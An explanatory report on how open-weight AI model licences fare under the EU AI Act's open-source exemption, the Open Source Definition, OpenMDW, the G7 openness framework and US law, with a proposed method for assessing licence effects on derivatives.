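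The European Commission (2025) gives four examples of licence terms that disqualify a model from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption: a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on distribution, a restriction that starts at a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. FLUX.1 [dev] would therefore lose the exemption because of its non-commercial clause, and Llama because of its 700-million-user threshold. A model under a copyleft licence can keep the exemption, because licensors may require credit and the same or comparable terms for derivatives.

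Licensors may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such a restriction has to be proportionate and can't unfairly target particular groups. A RAIL licence with a short list of dangerous uses might meet these conditions. Google's older Gemma terms are more doubtful, since a general ban on sexually explicit chatbots is hard to defend as protection against a significant public danger.

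This safety exception covers only how people use a model. The Commission defines modification separately, as a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". Read literally, that definition would disqualify a licence with NVIDIA's former guardrail clause, which ended the licence of anyone who weakened a safeguard without replacing it. A developer could therefore forbid its model's use in weapons and keep the exemption, but lose it by forbidding people to remove the model's refusals. The Commission may not have intended this, and a developer could argue that its guardrail clause is a restriction on dangerous uses.

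The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk. The developer of such a model must meet all five duties, whatever the licence, and must also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting the weights makes sense only until the developer publishes them.

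### Applying the EU test to Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open

Neither licence is likely to qualify for the exemption, although no authority appears to have ruled on either. Both licences require large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay.

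The European Commission also treats a model as monetised if academics can use it freely but others have to pay above "a certain scale". Revenue is a measure of scale, so this appears to cover a revenue threshold, although Moonshot could object that the Commission's example of a threshold concerns users. K3's rule that large products must display its name is easier to defend as attribution, though requiring a prominent on-screen credit goes further than requiring users to keep a copyright notice. Moonshot doesn't claim to meet an open-source standard, and Willison noted that it consistently calls K3 "open weight".

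Changing the licence might not help Moonshot anyway. A common approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts N at 104 billion for K3, so K3 would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time and would reach that level after about 40 trillion. Developers now often train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so K3 is probably above the threshold, while Muse Spark Open could be on either side. Further training after the main run also counts.

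If K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot would gain nothing under this exemption by switching to the MIT licence. A developer of smaller models, which most people use to build derivatives, would save some paperwork by choosing a permissive licence. The saving is modest because the developer would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. TechCentral.ie linked Meta's release strategy to the exemption, but the link is much stronger for Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, than for Muse Spark Open.

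### When the maker of a fork takes on EU duties

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider, with legal duties of their own, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third guide is relative to the base model's training compute. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company updating all its weights would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. A company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 0.007% of the original compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists fixed thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations or, for models with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵. Under the guidelines,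 these apply only when the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute.

This rule probably deters very few forks. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold for now, and the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not apply to hobbyists. A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the changes and the new data. The burden is much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the new model is then presumed to have it too.

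The one-third compute threshold is also a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute, and merging two models takes no training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) stresses that compute isn't the only criterion, so a change that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. The Commission's FAQ, however, mentions only the threshold.

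Orrick adds that the guidelines do not settle whether successive changes by one modifier count together. A similar problem arises when different modifiers build on each other's work. The mathematics model Llemma had over a third more training than Llama 2, but Meta did most of the extra training itself when it turned Llama 2 into a coding model. The outside team that added the mathematics did extra training equal to much less than a third of Llama 2's.

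A restrictive base licence can prevent a company that heavily modifies a model from using the open-source exemption. For example, a company that retrains FLUX.1 [dev] enough to become a provider has to keep the non-commercial terms, so it can't release the result under a free licence. It could have used the exemption if the base model had been under Apache.

A licence can also shift a provider's duties to somebody else. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there as the model's provider. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the EU, which might have this effect. A European company that ignored the exclusion could then face a contract claim from MiniMax and also have a provider's duties for a model it hadn't trained.

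### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recall of an open-weight model could stop only further downloads from official pages.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

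A free licence doesn't remove the duty to publish that summary, so the AI Office could pursue these companies without deciding whether their licences qualified for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Gemma 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

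Other parts of the Act apply to AI systems whatever licence their models have. From 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The ban targets the harm from celebrity adapters more directly than a non-commercial clause does. It may be harder to apply to someone who publishes only an adapter, because an adapter is only part of a system.

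### The Open Source Initiative and clauses on outputs

The Open Source Initiative rejects even the safety restrictions that the EU would allow. Its rule against discrimination between fields of endeavour excludes licences that ban building weapons, just as it excludes those that ban commercial use. The rule is meant to ensure that nobody needs the author's approval for their purpose. A model under a RAIL licence might therefore keep the EU exemption without being open source.

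In 2024 the Open Source Initiative added a definition for AI systems, which The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) summarises as the freedom to use, study, modify and share them. According to TechTarget, the Initiative originally wanted developers to share their training data but settled for detailed documentation where they can't. This information can help someone modifying a model check what the base model learned, but the definition doesn't require the developer to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

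The Initiative's members have found clauses about outputs harder to judge. In December 2025 Josh Berkus, a board member, asked the Initiative's licence-review list about the NUS share-alike licence and two related ones, all of which define derivatives to include models trained to imitate the original's outputs. The share-alike licence would let people train such models but require them to license those models on the same terms. Berkus asked whether this broke the rule that a licence mustn't restrict other software, and whether such a clause had any effect under copyright law.

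The argument for the clause is that if copyleft covers only the weights, a company can distil an open model into a closed one and share nothing. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2025) cites a report that Meta had used Gemma and Qwen to refine a closed model. Duan had drafted the licence to prevent this, but withdrew it because it was probably incompatible with the Initiative's definition and because nobody could reliably verify that distillation had taken place.

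Duan worries that large-scale distillation could push developers away from open releases and towards service contracts that ban distillation, though he acknowledges that DeepSeek and Qwen have moved the other way. A licence clause on outputs might therefore keep some base models available, but it would also put conditions on student models that contain none of the base models' weights.

### OpenMDW and the G7 framework

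The Linux Foundation designed OpenMDW to remove most of these questions. Anyone who makes a derivative must keep the licence text and original notices but can release the new work under different terms. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) explains that the first version put no restrictions on use or outputs. The Foundation meant it to fit the AI Act's wording and the Open Source Initiative's principles.

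The Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW on 28 May 2026. Red Hat's Richard Fontana told TechTarget that some people may think the licence's clause on copyright suits goes too far, because they believe developers misused open-source code as training data. He saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache.

OpenMDW also avoids the EU guidelines' assumption that open-source licensing is a use of copyright. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that weights are just data and contain no copyrightable work. If he is right, an Apache licence on weights may grant permission that users don't need. OpenMDW's broader grant gives users permission whichever right turns out to apply.

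On 2 June 2026, the G7 digital ministers published a framework that replaces the division between open and closed models with four levels of openness. The top two levels are open-source AI with open data and open-source AI without it, and the lower two are "open weights" and "weights available". TechTarget reports that none of the 40 non-closed models in O'Grady's survey reached the top two levels. The framework also criticises "open washing", such as using the Apache label while withholding the weights, training data or code.

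The framework provides shared labels but does not set terms that a licence must include for derivatives. The "weights available" label is also too broad to predict how a licence affects forks, because it would probably cover both Kimi K3, whose licence lets almost anyone make and keep a derivative, and EXAONE, whose developer claims to own every derivative.

The following results are a reading of the published tests, not rulings.

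| Licence or clause | Open Source Definition | EU exemption, if there is no systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Passes | Passes |
| Copyleft | Passes | Passes |
| OpenMDW | Written to pass | Written to pass |
| RAIL list of forbidden uses | Fails | May pass if the list is narrow |
| NVIDIA's former guardrail clause | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| FLUX.1 [dev], non-commercial use | Fails | Fails |
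| Llama, user threshold | Fails | Fails |
| Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, revenue threshold | Fails | Probably fails |

### The United States

American federal policy has generally supported open-weight models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them but left the decision to developers. A year later, officials considered restricting Chinese models rather than a type of licence. Digital Trends reports that White House officials also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted NVIDIA hardware.

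K3's licence could make American restrictions on Chinese models easier to enforce. Webster and Xu argue that Moonshot's attempt to earn money from American hosts exposes it to a new risk, because the contracts that larger hosts must sign give the government a transaction to regulate. Any restriction would have to define when a heavily modified American fork stops being a Chinese model.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 may apply to some people who modify AI models, but it probably has little effect on forks of current open-weight models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, someone who slightly modified a large enough model might count as a developer, but the heavier duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. By the approximation used above, K3 would have needed about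 160 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold. The law makes no exception for permissive licences.

### What an assessment of a licence would record

A sound assessment would start with a specific version of a model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot planned to release the weights of K3's successor on 4 November under an "open license". It is unclear from that phrase whether K3's revenue condition applies to the new model. The Legal 500 advises organisations not to extend their approval of one version to later ones, because the terms may change.

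| Record | What to measure | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives before and after | Monthly counts for the model and its closest substitutes, with companies and individuals separate | Hugging Face holds much of the data but has published mainly totals |
| Shares by family | Each family's share of new derivatives and the effective number of families | Lambert and Brand publish shares by developer |
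| Compliance | Licence tags, notices and actual use in a random sample | Academic teams audit tags and notices; lawyers check use privately |
| Safety | The same tests on the base model and a random sample of derivatives | Individual research teams, usually once and on small groups |

The counts should begin well before each licence change. Hugging Face could publish them with the dates of the changes, so that researchers could begin a proper comparison.

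Compliance is harder to observe because the best evidence is often confidential. The Legal 500 reports that buyers and investors may now ask which open-weight models a company uses and on what terms. Their lawyers may know about breaches that public audits cannot detect. Many companies do not know which models they use, because software component lists often leave them out.

Safety tests would need much larger samples than researchers have used so far. If testers examined 300 random derivatives and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous derivatives could still be about 1%. If a new licence cut the share of derivatives failing a safety test from 10% to 7%, testers would need to test about 1,350 derivatives from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

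Random sampling would also miss most of the rare models deliberately made dangerous, so testers should search for those separately, as 10a Labs did for models without refusals. The AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose models, but most forks fall below its threshold for new providers. No public body appears to test a representative sample of derivatives regularly.
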